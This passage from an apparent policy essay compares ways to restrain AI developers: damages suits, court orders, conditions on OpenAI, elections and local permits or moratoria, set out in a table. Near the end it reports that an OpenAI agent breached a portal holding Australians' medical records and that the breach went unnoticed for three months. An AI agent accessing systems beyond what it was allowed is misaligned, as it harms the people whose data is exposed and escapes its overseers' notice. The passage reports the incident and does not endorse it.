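or about six and a half weeks. The true delay might be longer, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. It would also fall on every user of the missing data centres, including hospitals and universities, and on developers regardless of how careful they are. A national moratorium of the kind Senator Sanders wants would be harder to avoid, but companies could still build abroad.

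### Speed, precision and access

| Route | Who can use it | How fast it can work | What it can target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit for compensation | Injured people and attorneys general | Usually years | Harm from a particular product |
| Suit for an order | Attorneys general, and nonprofits with standing | Weeks or months for a temporary order; years for a final one | A single practice, if the judge can define it |
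| Conditions on OpenAI | Two attorneys general and the foundation's safety committee | Potentially days | One company's releases and governance |
| Election | Eligible voters, with heavy influence from donors | Up to two years, plus the time to pass a law | Who writes the law, seldom what it says about AI |
| Permit or moratorium | Local residents and their councils; state governments | Weeks or months | A site or an area |

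A temporary court order best combines speed and precision if the plaintiffs ask for something narrow. Florida would probably have a better chance of stopping one dangerous kind of test than of putting all of OpenAI's future models under outside supervision. An election is the least precise of these routes, but the only one that can produce a general law for every American developer.

People outside the United States can use very few of these powers. An Australian whose medical records were on the portal that an OpenAI agent breached cannot vote in Florida or sit on a Wisconsin council. They could try to sue OpenAI in California, but they would first have to find out that the agent had breached the portal, and the Australian government did not know for three months.
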